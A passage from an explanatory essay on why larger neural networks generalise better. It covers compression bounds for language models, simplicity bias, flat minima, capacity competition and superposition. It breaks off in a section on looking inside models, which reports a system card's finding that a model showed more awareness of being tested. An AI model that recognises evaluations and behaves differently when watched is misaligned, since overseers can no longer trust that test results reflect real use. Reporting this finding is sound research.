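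Training picks a rule after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for all candidate rules at once. We therefore give each rule $h$ a weight $P(h)$ in advance, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$. The total chance of any failure is then at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2/\Delta^2} = \delta P(h)$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

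$$\text{expected loss} \le \text{training loss} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

The bound on the generalisation gap depends on the weight $P(h)$ given to the rule $h$ that training found, not on the number of parameters or the number of rules the model could have learned. If we give more weight to rules with shorter descriptions, then $\log 1/P(h)$ is at most about $c\log 2 + 2\log c$ for a rule that takes $c$ bits to store. We can therefore compute the bound by training a model, compressing it, and measuring the compressed model's file size and training loss.

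Suppose an image classifier is trained on 50,000 pictures, and we want a guarantee that holds with 95% probability. If the classifier compresses to 1,000 bytes, its error on new pictures is at most 24 percentage points above its training error. This bound is the same whether the classifier has a million parameters or a billion. Without compression, the 1.6 million parameters of Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network, stored at 32 bits each, would give a useless bound of about 1,900 percentage points.

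The bound also distinguishes a network trained on random labels from one trained on real labels, which parameter counting could not do. A network that has memorised random labels for 50,000 pictures in ten classes must contain those labels, which cannot be compressed below about 166,000 bits. The bound is then 107 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. A network trained on the real labels can have a much shorter description. Wilson cites a bound of this type which guarantees that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6% of new CIFAR-10 pictures.

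Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection that description length depends on the description language has limited force here. The theorem holds for any language chosen in advance, and an unsuitable choice only loosens the bound. But failure to compress a model does not show that it generalises poorly.

### A bound for language models

Documents are the natural independent examples for a language model, but modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Finzi and colleagues therefore derived a bound for individual tokens. At each position, they hold the preceding text fixed and compare the model's loss on the actual next token with its average loss over the tokens that could have come next. Successive tokens depend on each other, but each difference averages to zero given the preceding text, which is enough to bound the sum of these differences.

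For a model with $N$ parameters, $D$ training tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the result is

$$\text{expected loss} \le \text{training loss} + C\log V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{quantisation gap}, \qquad C \approx \frac{N}{D}\,b\log 2.$$

Here $b$ is the number of bits per parameter after quantisation, which means rounding each parameter to one of a few values. $C$ is the length of the model's description per training token. $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss on individual tokens varies around the loss implied by the model's own probabilities. The quantisation gap is the increase in training loss caused by the rounding. The term $\sqrt{2C}$ is the penalty for smoothing, in which Finzi and colleagues mix the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing to limit the loss on any single token. The guarantee strictly covers only this rounded and smoothed copy of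 the model.

They work through a typical case with 20 tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, which makes $C$ about 1/9:

| Term | Size in nats per token | Does it shrink as models grow? |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, $C\log V$ | 1.22 | No |
| Loss variation, $\Sigma\sqrt{C}$ | 0.03 | Yes |
| Smoothing, $\sqrt{2C}$ | 0.47 | No |
| Quantisation gap | 0.10 | Yes |
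| Total | about 1.8 | Slightly |

With a training loss of about 2 nats, the new bound guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8 nats. This is not vacuous, because guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11 nats. Earlier token-level bounds had a square root in the leading term, which would have made that term about 2.6 nats instead of 1.22. The new bound still allows a generalisation gap almost as large as the training loss, while the real gap is close to zero.

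Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used the training checkpoints closest to 20 tokens per parameter and quantised the models to 4 bits, leaving out the largest model because it did not quantise properly. For the others, the loss variation followed $\Sigma \approx 0.27 + 8337\,N^{-0.54}$, which gives about 0.75 for 70 million parameters and 0.39 for a billion. The quantisation gap also shrank as model size increased.

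Compute-optimal training keeps the number of parameters per token constant, so at a fixed number of bits per parameter, $C$ and the two terms that depend only on it also stay constant. In the worked case, these two terms make up more than nine tenths of the total. In this version of the bound, the claim that larger models provably generalise better therefore depends on two other terms, which are small.

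### How much information a model stores

To show that the large terms should shrink too, Finzi and colleagues estimated a model's description length without counting its parameters. Imagine a sender and a receiver who have identical copies of an untrained model. The sender uses the model to compress the first batch of text and transmits it, then both train their copies on that batch. They repeat this until the receiver has the whole data set and an identical trained model. The length of the message is the sum of the losses during training. Subtracting what it would have cost to send the same text with the finished model leaves an estimate of the information in the model:

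$$\text{information in the model} \lesssim \sum_{k=1}^{D}\left(\text{loss on token } k \text{ during training} - \text{final model's loss on token } k\right).$$

This is the area between the training curve and its final level. In the Pythia models it grew as about $6\times10^5\,N^{0.5}$ bits, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent. A model with 100 times as many parameters, trained on 100 times as many tokens, would store only about ten times as much information, so its description length per token would be about a tenth as large. The leading term of the bound would shrink in proportion.

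For the models they tested, however, this estimate was larger than the one from quantisation. The formula gives about 19 bits per parameter for a model with a billion parameters. This is five times the storage limit that Morris and colleagues measured, so the estimate can only be a loose upper limit at this size. The two estimates become equal at around 20 to 30 billion parameters, which is more than the largest Pythia model has.

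Wilson claims that larger models take less total memory to store after training, whereas Finzi and colleagues found that the total grows, but more slowly than the model. Both can hold because they concern different comparisons. With a fixed data set, training a larger model may produce a more compact solution. In compute-optimal training, the data grow with the model, and so does the amount worth learning. Larger language models in this second setting can therefore be called "simpler" only per parameter or per training token.

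The slow growth also follows from the Chinchilla formula. If the loss falls during training as $B/D^{b}$, where $b$ is now the formula's exponent for data, the area above the final level is $\frac{b}{1-b}\,B\,D^{1-b}$, which grows more slowly than $D$. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this shows that the complexity is low but doesn't explain why. A training curve with a different shape would have given a different answer, so the argument assumes part of the regularity that a theory of scaling should explain.

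The generalisation gap is a small part of a language model's test loss, so the bound helps to explain why overfitting doesn't cancel the improvement with size, but not where the improvement comes from. It also covers only next-token prediction after contexts like those in the training data. Finzi and colleagues note that it does not directly constrain performance on whole sequences or the quality of the text a model writes.

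### Why training might find simple functions

If compressible solutions generalise, we still need to explain why training finds them. One possible reason is that randomly chosen parameters are most likely to produce them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 128 possible input combinations, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, possible functions. They set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time.

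The probability that a random network computes a given function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the function's complexity, estimated with a standard compression method. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^{K}$. For example, there are $2^{80}$ times as many functions with complexity 100 as with complexity 20, but each is about $2^{80}$ times less likely. The two effects cancel, so the function a random network computes is about equally likely to have any complexity. By contrast, a function picked uniformly from all possible functions would almost certainly be complicated.

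Mingard and colleagues then weakened this preference by drawing the initial parameters of networks with tanh activation functions from a wider distribution. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more likely than the average function, but this no longer offset the much larger number of complicated ones. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, these networks did much worse than the original ones on the other 64 when the target function was simple. When it was very complex, both kinds of network did badly.

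They also used the measured preference to predict the results of training. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its probability in random networks by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training data. The product closely matched the complexity of the functions that SGD found. This is good evidence that the preference exists before training and shapes the outcome of training.

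The experiment varied the initial parameters rather than network size, so it doesn't show that larger networks have a stronger preference. An earlier version, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), includes evidence against this. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, adding layers to tanh networks with widely spread initial parameters made them generalise worse, much as spreading the parameters further did.

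A preference for simplicity can also favour the wrong rule. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that an easy solution to a hard problem is probably a shortcut, which works on held-out data from the same source but fails elsewhere. In the mango example, "good if brown" is as simple as "good if soft". The paper uses a low-capacity network to detect shortcuts in a data set, assuming that such a network can solve a hard problem only by finding a shortcut.

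### Flat minima

A related explanation concerns the shape of the loss around a solution. In a flat minimum, the parameters can change a good deal without raising the loss much. Rounding them therefore does little harm, so the solution can be stored with less precision, which connects flatness to the compression bounds. Finzi and colleagues use the same idea to argue that larger models should be easier to quantise. They found that the loss is sharply curved in relatively few directions, but they do not know why.

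Wilson measures flatness by effective dimensionality,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss in direction $i$ and $\alpha$ is a constant. A sharply curved direction adds almost 1 to the sum and a flat one almost nothing, so the total is roughly the number of directions that the data determine. (The learning coefficient, from singular learning theory, is a related measure for solutions where curvature alone is not informative enough.) In a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 and in a linear model, effective dimensionality rose until the models could fit the data and then fell, along with test error.

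Wilson attributes the fall to flat solutions taking up a growing share of parameter space as the number of parameters increases. In many dimensions, small differences in width become large differences in volume. If a flat region is 10% wider than another region in each of 1,000 directions, its volume is about $10^{41}$ times larger. Training would then be much more likely to end up in the flat region even if nothing steered it there.

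Flatness is an imperfect measure, however, because it depends on the network's parameter values as well as the function they compute. In many networks, multiplying one layer's parameters by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the curvature but not the function. Wilson concedes that one can therefore construct flat solutions that generalise no better than sharp ones, but argues that flatness and generalisation are still linked in practice because flatter solutions are usually more compressible.

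### Tests without gradient descent

If volume explains generalisation, a network picked at random from all those that fit the data should generalise about as well as a trained one. Researchers call this idea the volume hypothesis. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes it as the claim that, apart from the loss, relative volume mainly determines the kind of network gradient descent produces.

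The simplest test is "guess and check", which draws random parameters until a network fits the training data, then measures that network's test accuracy. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks found this way generalise about as well as trained ones, and Wilson relies on this result. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) found that typical solutions of a small network had much higher test accuracy than solutions found by ordinary training.

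Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced Chiang and colleagues' result to a poor choice of initial parameters, which had made SGD stop improving too early. They repeated the comparison with 2,000 small convolutional networks per method, each fitting 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initial parameters, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, against 82.8% for guess and check. With standard initial parameters, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check did not change. SGD almost always improved the test accuracy even when it started from a guessed network that already fitted the data perfectly.

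They then varied the networks' size. Wider networks did better when trained with SGD, but networks found by random guessing did about equally well at every width, and the chance that a random network fitted the data didn't change either. SGD also left wider networks with a larger distance between the images and the boundary separating the two classes, a kind of simplicity closer to smoothness than to a short description. Adding layers made guessed networks worse and trained ones worse or no better. In these experiments, the benefit of width came from SGD. This contradicts Wilson's account, in which good solutions take up more of the space as networks grow, but not Hubinger's, which attributes the preference to architecture and SGD together.

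In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for matrix factorisation, in which a simplified network has to reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements. The matrix has low rank, meaning a few patterns generate all its entries. As the network gets wider, the accuracy of guess and check on new measurements falls to chance, while gradient descent does well at every width. Intuitively, each entry of a very wide random network's matrix is a sum of many independent contributions, so the entries become nearly independent and fitting some of them reveals little about the rest. Guess and check improves with more layers, and in the linear case its accuracy approaches perfect as the number of layers grows. This fits the fact that a product of many random matrices is close to having very low rank.

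Guess and check is only feasible with a few dozen training examples, which may have biased the comparison. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. This let them go up to 600 training images, although some runs took more than three weeks. Their networks had about 76,000 parameters, each either +1 or −1, and a version with a wider hidden layer had 152,000. For MNIST, they obtained these test accuracies:

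| Training images | Standard: typical fitting network | Standard: gradient descent | Wider: typical fitting network | Wider: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.9% | 59.5% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 68.7% | 84.1% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 77.1% | 89.0% |

With 30 images, gradient descent beat the typical fitting network by about 30 percentage points, but with 600 images the advantage was only 12 to 14 points. The advantage also shrank with more data on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias accounts for more as data increase. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with work by Yang and colleagues, who used larger data sets and often found typical solutions as good as trained ones.

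Unlike in Peleg and Hein's experiments, doubling the width helped the randomly sampled networks here, by 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points on MNIST and by between −0.1 and +1.7 points on Fashion-MNIST. These gains are small and come from a single doubling in networks with unusually coarse parameters, so it is uncertain whether the share of good solutions keeps growing up to the size of a modern language model.

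## The view that larger models have room to learn and keep more

Much of the evidence for the simplicity view comes from small networks that fit their training data perfectly. Language models don't fit theirs perfectly, and a larger one does better mainly because it captures patterns that a smaller one misses. A second explanation for the benefits of size is that a small model misses these patterns because the tasks in its training set compete for parameters, and common tasks leave little room for rare ones.

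### Loss that more data cannot remove

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue from scaling laws that slower learning can't be the only reason small models miss patterns. If it were, more data would let a small model catch up. But in the Chinchilla formula, unlimited data removes the data term and leaves the parameter term $A/N^a$, which only a larger model can reduce.

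With the coefficients given earlier, a model with 1 billion parameters has a predicted loss of 2.56 after 20 billion tokens and 2.22 after unlimited data. A compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters has a predicted loss of 2.02. More data could reduce the difference between the two models by up to 0.34, but removing the remaining 0.2 requires more parameters. By the same formula, any compute-optimal model with more than about 7 billion parameters has a lower predicted loss than the 1-billion-parameter model, however much data the smaller model gets.

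Huang and colleagues support this argument with two different exponents, 0.46 for the loss with unlimited data and 0.34 for the compute-optimal loss. The formula doesn't produce this difference, because the data term in a compute-optimal model is a fixed multiple of the parameter term, so both losses fall with the same exponent. The argument doesn't need the exponents to differ, but it assumes that the formula holds for far more data than anyone has used to fit it, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not.

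### Which features a small model leaves out

To find out what the missing part consists of, Huang and colleagues built a toy model that learns several regression tasks at once. Each task has its own features, which the model must reproduce from the input. All tasks share an encoder that compresses the input to $m$ numbers, where $m$ is the model's width, and each task has its own linear readout from these numbers. A feature's strength $\lambda$ is the error it adds to its task if the encoder drops it, and a task's frequency $\pi$ is its share of the training examples. Huang and colleagues prove that the encoder with the lowest total loss keeps the $m$ features with the highest utility, where

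$$\text{utility} = \pi \times \lambda.$$

Suppose a common task has frequency 0.95 and a rare one 0.05, and the features of both have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.238, 0.106, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05. The rare task's first feature therefore ranks fifth, so only a model of width five or more keeps it.

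| Width | Common features kept | Rare features kept | Error on common task | Error on rare task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 13% | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 13% | 39% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 7% | 24% |
| 16 | 13 | 3 | 5% | 17% |

(The errors are relative to a model that has learned nothing about the task.)

The two tasks are equally hard, and a model of width four could represent the rare task's first feature, but only by dropping the common task's fourth feature, which would raise the total loss by about 0.009. So the small model fails at the rare task because of how training allocates its capacity, even though it has enough capacity for that task alone. If the rare task made up 6% of the examples instead of 5%, its first feature would rank fourth and the same model would learn it. Huang and colleagues suggest that teaching a task by raising its frequency in the training data may take less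 compute than training a larger model.

A complex task has the same disadvantage as a rare one, because its strength is spread over many features, each with low utility. Huang and colleagues varied complexity as well as frequency, and found that a common task's weaker features sometimes ranked below a rarer task's leading features. The order of learning changed accordingly.

The theorem predicted the results of training well. With 32 tasks of one feature each, a model learned the $k$-th most common task once its width reached about $k$. When the tasks had many features, extra width mainly improved performance on the rarer tasks. Training for 1 million steps instead of 100,000 didn't make up for a lack of width. On the tasks that didn't fit into a model, its error was still roughly that of always predicting the average.

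### Forgetting between rare examples

The utility ranking describes the end result of training. Huang and colleagues also studied how a wide model learns from examples it rarely sees. A rare example turns the encoder slightly towards the rare feature, but the many common examples that follow before the next rare one can turn it back.

They calculated this for a single neuron shared by two tasks. A slightly more general form of the calculation covers wider encoders. Suppose a rare example turns the encoder's weakest common direction by a small angle $\theta_0$ towards the rare feature. If that direction has utility $\mu$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, then after $G$ steps on common examples the remaining angle is

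$$\theta_G \approx e^{-2\eta\mu G}\,\theta_0.$$

In the example above, an encoder of width $m$ trained only on the common task keeps its $m$ strongest features, and the weakest of these has utility $0.95/m^2$. This is 0.059 at width four and 0.0037 at width sixteen, so the wider model forgets the rare feature sixteen times more slowly.

Huang and colleagues express the same idea as a bound on gradients, which determine how training changes each parameter. Common tasks change the encoder only through the part of their signal that it doesn't yet capture. If $\delta$ is that part and $\mu_1$ is the utility of the strongest common feature, the gradient from the common tasks is at most $2\sqrt{\mu_1\delta}$. A wide model captures nearly all of the common signal, so $\delta$ is small and the common tasks produce only weak gradients. But this is only an upper limit, and the average gradient from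 the common tasks is also zero in a narrow model that has finished learning them. The important difference between wide and narrow models is how strongly the common tasks pull them back after a rare example has moved them.

To test retention separately from frequency, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then put all the missed examples into a single batch. The length of the gap mattered, especially in narrow models, although the utility ranking predicts no effect because the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow models picked up some of the task's signal from each of these batches but lost it before the next, while wide models kept enough for the signal to accumulate over training. The mechanism therefore depends partly on timing, which a count of available dimensions doesn't capture.

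### The same tests in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained language models on up to 210 billion tokens, using the architecture and data of OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The models had nominal sizes of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. Nobody knows exactly how often a natural task occurs in web text, so the researchers added two artificial tasks at controlled frequencies.

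Both tasks use 100 ordinary tokens, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model is given two of these tokens in a row and must predict one of two labels, depending on whether the first value is smaller. In modular addition, it must predict the token whose value is the sum of the two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. The researchers trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested on the other half, so memorising the training pairs wouldn't produce a good test score.

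Larger models learned much rarer versions of both tasks, and their accuracy on the test pairs also rose. In modular addition, only larger models that saw the task often enough showed grokking, a delayed jump from memorising the training examples to performing well on new ones.

These results could still mean that larger models learn everything faster, including rare tasks. To check this, Huang and colleagues compared models at the same general language-modelling loss. With 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch of about 4 million tokens, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve, so size seemed to affect only the speed of learning. With one example per batch, the smaller models first followed the larger ones and then stopped improving on the task, one size after another, while their general loss kept falling. This is good evidence that the smaller models reached a limit that more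 training doesn't remove, at least over the length of these runs.

The gap between examples also affected the language models. Task loss was higher when the researchers inserted 100 examples every 100 batches than when they inserted one in every batch.

### What Huang and colleagues found inside the models

A model that has learned the comparison task should represent the order of the 100 tokens somewhere. Huang and colleagues looked for this order with distributed alignment search, a method that finds directions in the activations whose values can be swapped between inputs with a predictable effect on the answer. In a model that had clearly learned the task, they found a single direction in the first layer. When they replaced a token's value along this direction with the value from another input, the answer changed to the one expected for the other token in 96% of cases. For modular addition,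 they looked for Fourier modes, wave-like patterns over the possible sums. Earlier work had found these patterns in networks that do modular arithmetic.

Larger models and models that saw the tasks more often contained more of these features, and the features were associated with high test accuracy. This evidence from comparing model sizes is weaker than the swapping experiment. For the comparison task, it relies on a regression from the activations to the token order. This is a kind of probe, and it doesn't show that every model uses the order. For modular addition, Huang and colleagues added up the modes found in all layers, which puts the smallest model at a disadvantage because it has eight layers and the others have sixteen.

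They also measured interference between the comparison task and ordinary text. In the first layer, they selected the neurons with the largest task gradients and calculated the direction in which all 10,000 examples together would push them. They then compared this direction with the gradient from ordinary text in each batch. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the model with 20 million parameters and about 0.0001 ± 0.02 in the one with 1 billion. In the larger model, the text gradient was therefore almost perpendicular to the task direction.

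The average cosine of 0.10 is positive, so training on ordinary text pushed these neurons slightly towards better performance on the task. The problem is that the cosine fluctuates from batch to batch, which can obscure the signal from a few rare examples. Chance would produce some of this fluctuation. Random directions in $d$ dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the larger model's layers are 2,048 units wide, compared with 192 in the smaller model. If the researchers selected the same number of neurons in both models, this difference in width alone would shrink random overlaps by a factor of 3.3, compared with the measured factor of about 4.5. Wider models may therefore have less interference simply because they have more directions available.

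Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, provide independent evidence from fine-tuning. They trained small language models on English and Spanish text, then on Spanish alone. Rehearsal, which here meant mixing in text the model had generated itself, nearly eliminated forgetting unless the original training had already brought the model close to its capacity. Such a model had to overwrite old knowledge to absorb anything new. Rehearsal can therefore prevent forgetting when updates overwrite knowledge the model still has room for, but not when the model lacks room.

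Huang and colleagues don't consider their explanation complete. Larger models can also represent more functions and make better use of each example. The researchers experimented on two artificial tasks and didn't test models that were larger than 4 billion parameters or trained for much longer than usual.

### Superposition and interference

In the toy model of Huang and colleagues, the best encoder gives a feature its own dimension or drops it. Real networks also have a third option, superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks use it if each feature is rarely active.

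For example, two features can share one dimension if the network stores the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can then read out either feature without picking up the other, as long as only one is active. If both have the value 1, they cancel and both readings are zero, an error called interference. Interference becomes less frequent as the features are active less often, and according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), this readout then approaches perfect recovery. A purely linear readout would always lose at least half of each feature's variance.

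Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a similar toy model to ask how loss should depend on width. Their network compresses up to 10,240 features into $m$ dimensions and reconstructs them. They controlled how much superposition training produced by changing the weight decay.

With little superposition, the network represented the most frequent features and dropped the rest, much as in the model of Huang and colleagues. Its loss was proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$. In this case, the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies in the data do.

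With strong superposition, the network represented all the features along overlapping directions, and the loss fell roughly as $1/m$ for many frequency distributions. The squared components of a length-1 vector along $m$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average $1/m$. Two features with random directions therefore have an expected squared overlap of $1/m$. The squared error from interference is proportional to this overlap, so doubling the width halves the error. When frequencies fall very steeply, with $\alpha$ above about 1.5, errors on rare and poorly represented features dominate, and the exponent is closer to $2(\alpha-1)$.

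Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output head, the final matrix that turns activations into token scores. Squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as $1/m$. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as $1/m^{0.91\pm0.04}$, which is close to the predicted exponent of 1 but more than two error margins below it. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

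Shi and colleagues point out that this analysis measured only the output head, not the intermediate layers. In their view, it supports an interpretation of the head but doesn't identify the mechanism behind how loss scales throughout the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers vary width or feature frequencies.

The models in these families also get deeper as they get wider, so some of the improvement could come from depth. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, address this with separate terms for the two:

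$$L = E + \frac{k_1}{m} + \frac{k_2}{\ell} + \frac{k_3}{D^{1/3}},$$

where $E$ is again the irreducible error, $\ell$ is the number of layers, and $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ are fitted constants. They attribute the depth term to layers that do similar work and average out each other's errors. The number of parameters is roughly $12m^2\ell$, and at the best shape width and depth grow in proportion, so width grows as the cube root of model size. The loss due to model size then falls as $1/N^{1/3}$, close to the fitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.353. The formula agrees with loss data from Pythia and Chinchilla, but for Pythia the width and depth terms rest on only six models. Even if the formula is correct, width accounts for only a third of the reducible loss in a compute-optimal model with the best shape. Data accounts for half and depth for a sixth.

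Superposition also changes the errors we should expect from a small model. If Huang and colleagues' ranking applied directly, the model would lack rare features altogether, whereas with strong superposition it would represent them with more noise. The smaller OLMo models did stop improving on the rare task, which looks more like omission. But in Liu and colleagues' toy model of width $m$, only about $m^2/2$ features got nearly perpendicular directions, and less frequent ones overlapped more. That limit is about 18,000 features at the width of Huang and colleagues' 20-million-parameter model and 2.1 million at the width of their 1-billion-parameter model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would exceed the first limit and fit easily within the second.

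Overlap may sometimes speed up training. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), Shi and colleagues trained a simplified network to imitate another. They report that its loss fell with a fitted exponent up to ten times larger with superposition than without it. Nobody has shown a similar speed-up in language models.

### Skills as discrete units

In an older version of the capacity explanation, models learn knowledge in indivisible pieces, each of which might be a fact or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) call these pieces quanta in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that a model has either learned a quantum or not, that it learns the most frequently used quanta first, and that the $k$-th most frequently used quantum has a frequency proportional to $1/k^{\alpha+1}$.

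If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta a model can learn is proportional to its parameter count $N$. Adding up the frequencies of the quanta it hasn't learned gives a reducible loss proportional to $1/N^{\alpha}$. A smooth scaling law can therefore be the sum of many sudden improvements, each too small to notice in the average loss.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed this by training networks of different sizes on 500 subtasks, some of which appeared more often than others. Each subtask was to work out whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. Performance on a single subtask jumped once the network was large enough, while the average loss fell smoothly as network size increased.

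In the Pythia language models, a few tokens also showed a sudden drop in loss at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting a token of the second kind takes several quanta, though they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients, to find tokens that a small model predicts by the same means. Many groups had a recognisable theme. The sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of about 1.24, which is uncertain by at least 0.2, against an expected 1.08. But the expected value comes from a scaling exponent of 0.083 for the mean loss. Fits that first subtract the irreducible loss give a scaling exponent of about 0.35, which raises the expected value to 1.35. Both expected values are within the uncertainty, so the measurement doesn't test the theory very strictly.

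According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the simple picture often predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the assumption that skills are independent, because many build on others. It also notes that the groups of tokens often don't correspond to skills people can interpret.

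The theory does have a useful implication for repeated data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that further passes over the same corpus don't add examples of new rare skills. If a skill requires a minimum number of distinct examples, both model size and the amount of unique data limit how many skills a model can learn, so a larger model helps less when the data lack examples of the next skill. Huang and colleagues agree that models learn skills in order of usefulness, but their account doesn't need the skills to be discrete, and it adds a reason why small models don't retain the rare ones.

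### How the two explanations compare

The simplicity view predicts that, of two models trained on the same data, the larger has a solution with a shorter description. If larger models instead learn and keep more, their total description should get longer as they add rare features. Finzi and colleagues' estimate of the information in Pythia models grew with size, but the larger models had also trained on more data, so the result can't distinguish between the two views. All the Pythia models eventually saw about 300 billion tokens, so one could repeat the estimate at the end of training, when every size has seen the same data. However, the estimate is only a loose upper limit, so a small difference between sizes wouldn't mean much.

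The capacity view predicts that rare tasks should benefit most from extra parameters. The simplicity view doesn't directly predict this, and a stronger preference for simple rules could even lead a model to ignore a rule that applies to very few examples.

Both explanations can hold for the same task. In the comparison task of Huang and colleagues, storing the correct label for each of the 5,000 training pairs takes up to 5,000 bits. Storing the order of the 100 tokens takes only $\log_2(100!)$, or about 525 bits, and gives the right answer for every pair. A larger model that finds the order therefore stores more than a small model that never learns the task, but its solution is much simpler than that of a model that memorises the pairs. Huang and colleagues think that retaining individual examples makes the general rule possible, because the model can then combine evidence from examples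 far apart in training.

The two explanations may also apply to different situations. A preference for simple solutions matters most when a network can fit its training data in many ways, as image classifiers often can after many passes over a small data set. Language models usually can't fit everything in their training data, and that is when competition for parameters matters most.

An experiment could test whether larger models mainly have more room to learn and keep things or a stronger preference for simplicity. It would add two rare tasks with the same format and frequency to a fixed training set. One would follow a rule, and the other would have random answers that stay the same whenever a question recurs. If larger models mainly have a stronger preference for simplicity, they should do better than smaller models on the first task without storing more of the random answers. If they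 mainly have more room, they should do better on both.

A second experiment could test competition without changing the model's size. Gradient surgery techniques remove the part of one task's gradient that conflicts with another's. Researchers could use them to protect the rare comparison task from the gradients of ordinary text. If a small OLMo model then learned the task, interference would be the likely cause of its earlier failure. If it still failed, the cause would have to be something else, such as what the small model can represent or how efficiently it learns from each example.

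## The dispute over whether one must look inside

The proposed experiment with two rare tasks, one that follows a rule and one with random answers, would need only test scores. If larger models did better on the task with a rule, we would know they had learned something that works on new questions, but not what it was or whether it would work on questions of a different kind. Researchers disagree about how much this matters and what an explanation of the effect of size needs besides test results.

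### Why test scores leave the rule open

A test shows how a network behaves only on the inputs tested. The networks of Mingard and colleagues have 128 possible inputs, and $2^{64}$ different functions (about $1.8\times10^{19}$) agree on the 64 training inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{47}$ possible prompts of ten tokens, so any test covers only a tiny fraction of them.

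*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem underspecification. Like the two mango rules, solutions that fit the training data equally well can behave differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues, whom the paper cites, trained the same image classifier repeatedly, changing only the random seed. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test images but differed much more on distorted ones.

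Testing a model on a random sample can put an upper bound on its failure rate. If a model passes $n$ independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.03%. This is reassuring for most purposes, but a model used a million times a day could still fail 300 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests are drawn from the same distribution as real use. The case for looking inside the model is therefore strongest when rare failures are very harmful or when real use differs from the tests.

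### Models that recognise a test

The most capable models can sometimes tell tests from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the highlights reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, the recognition that a situation is a test, than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

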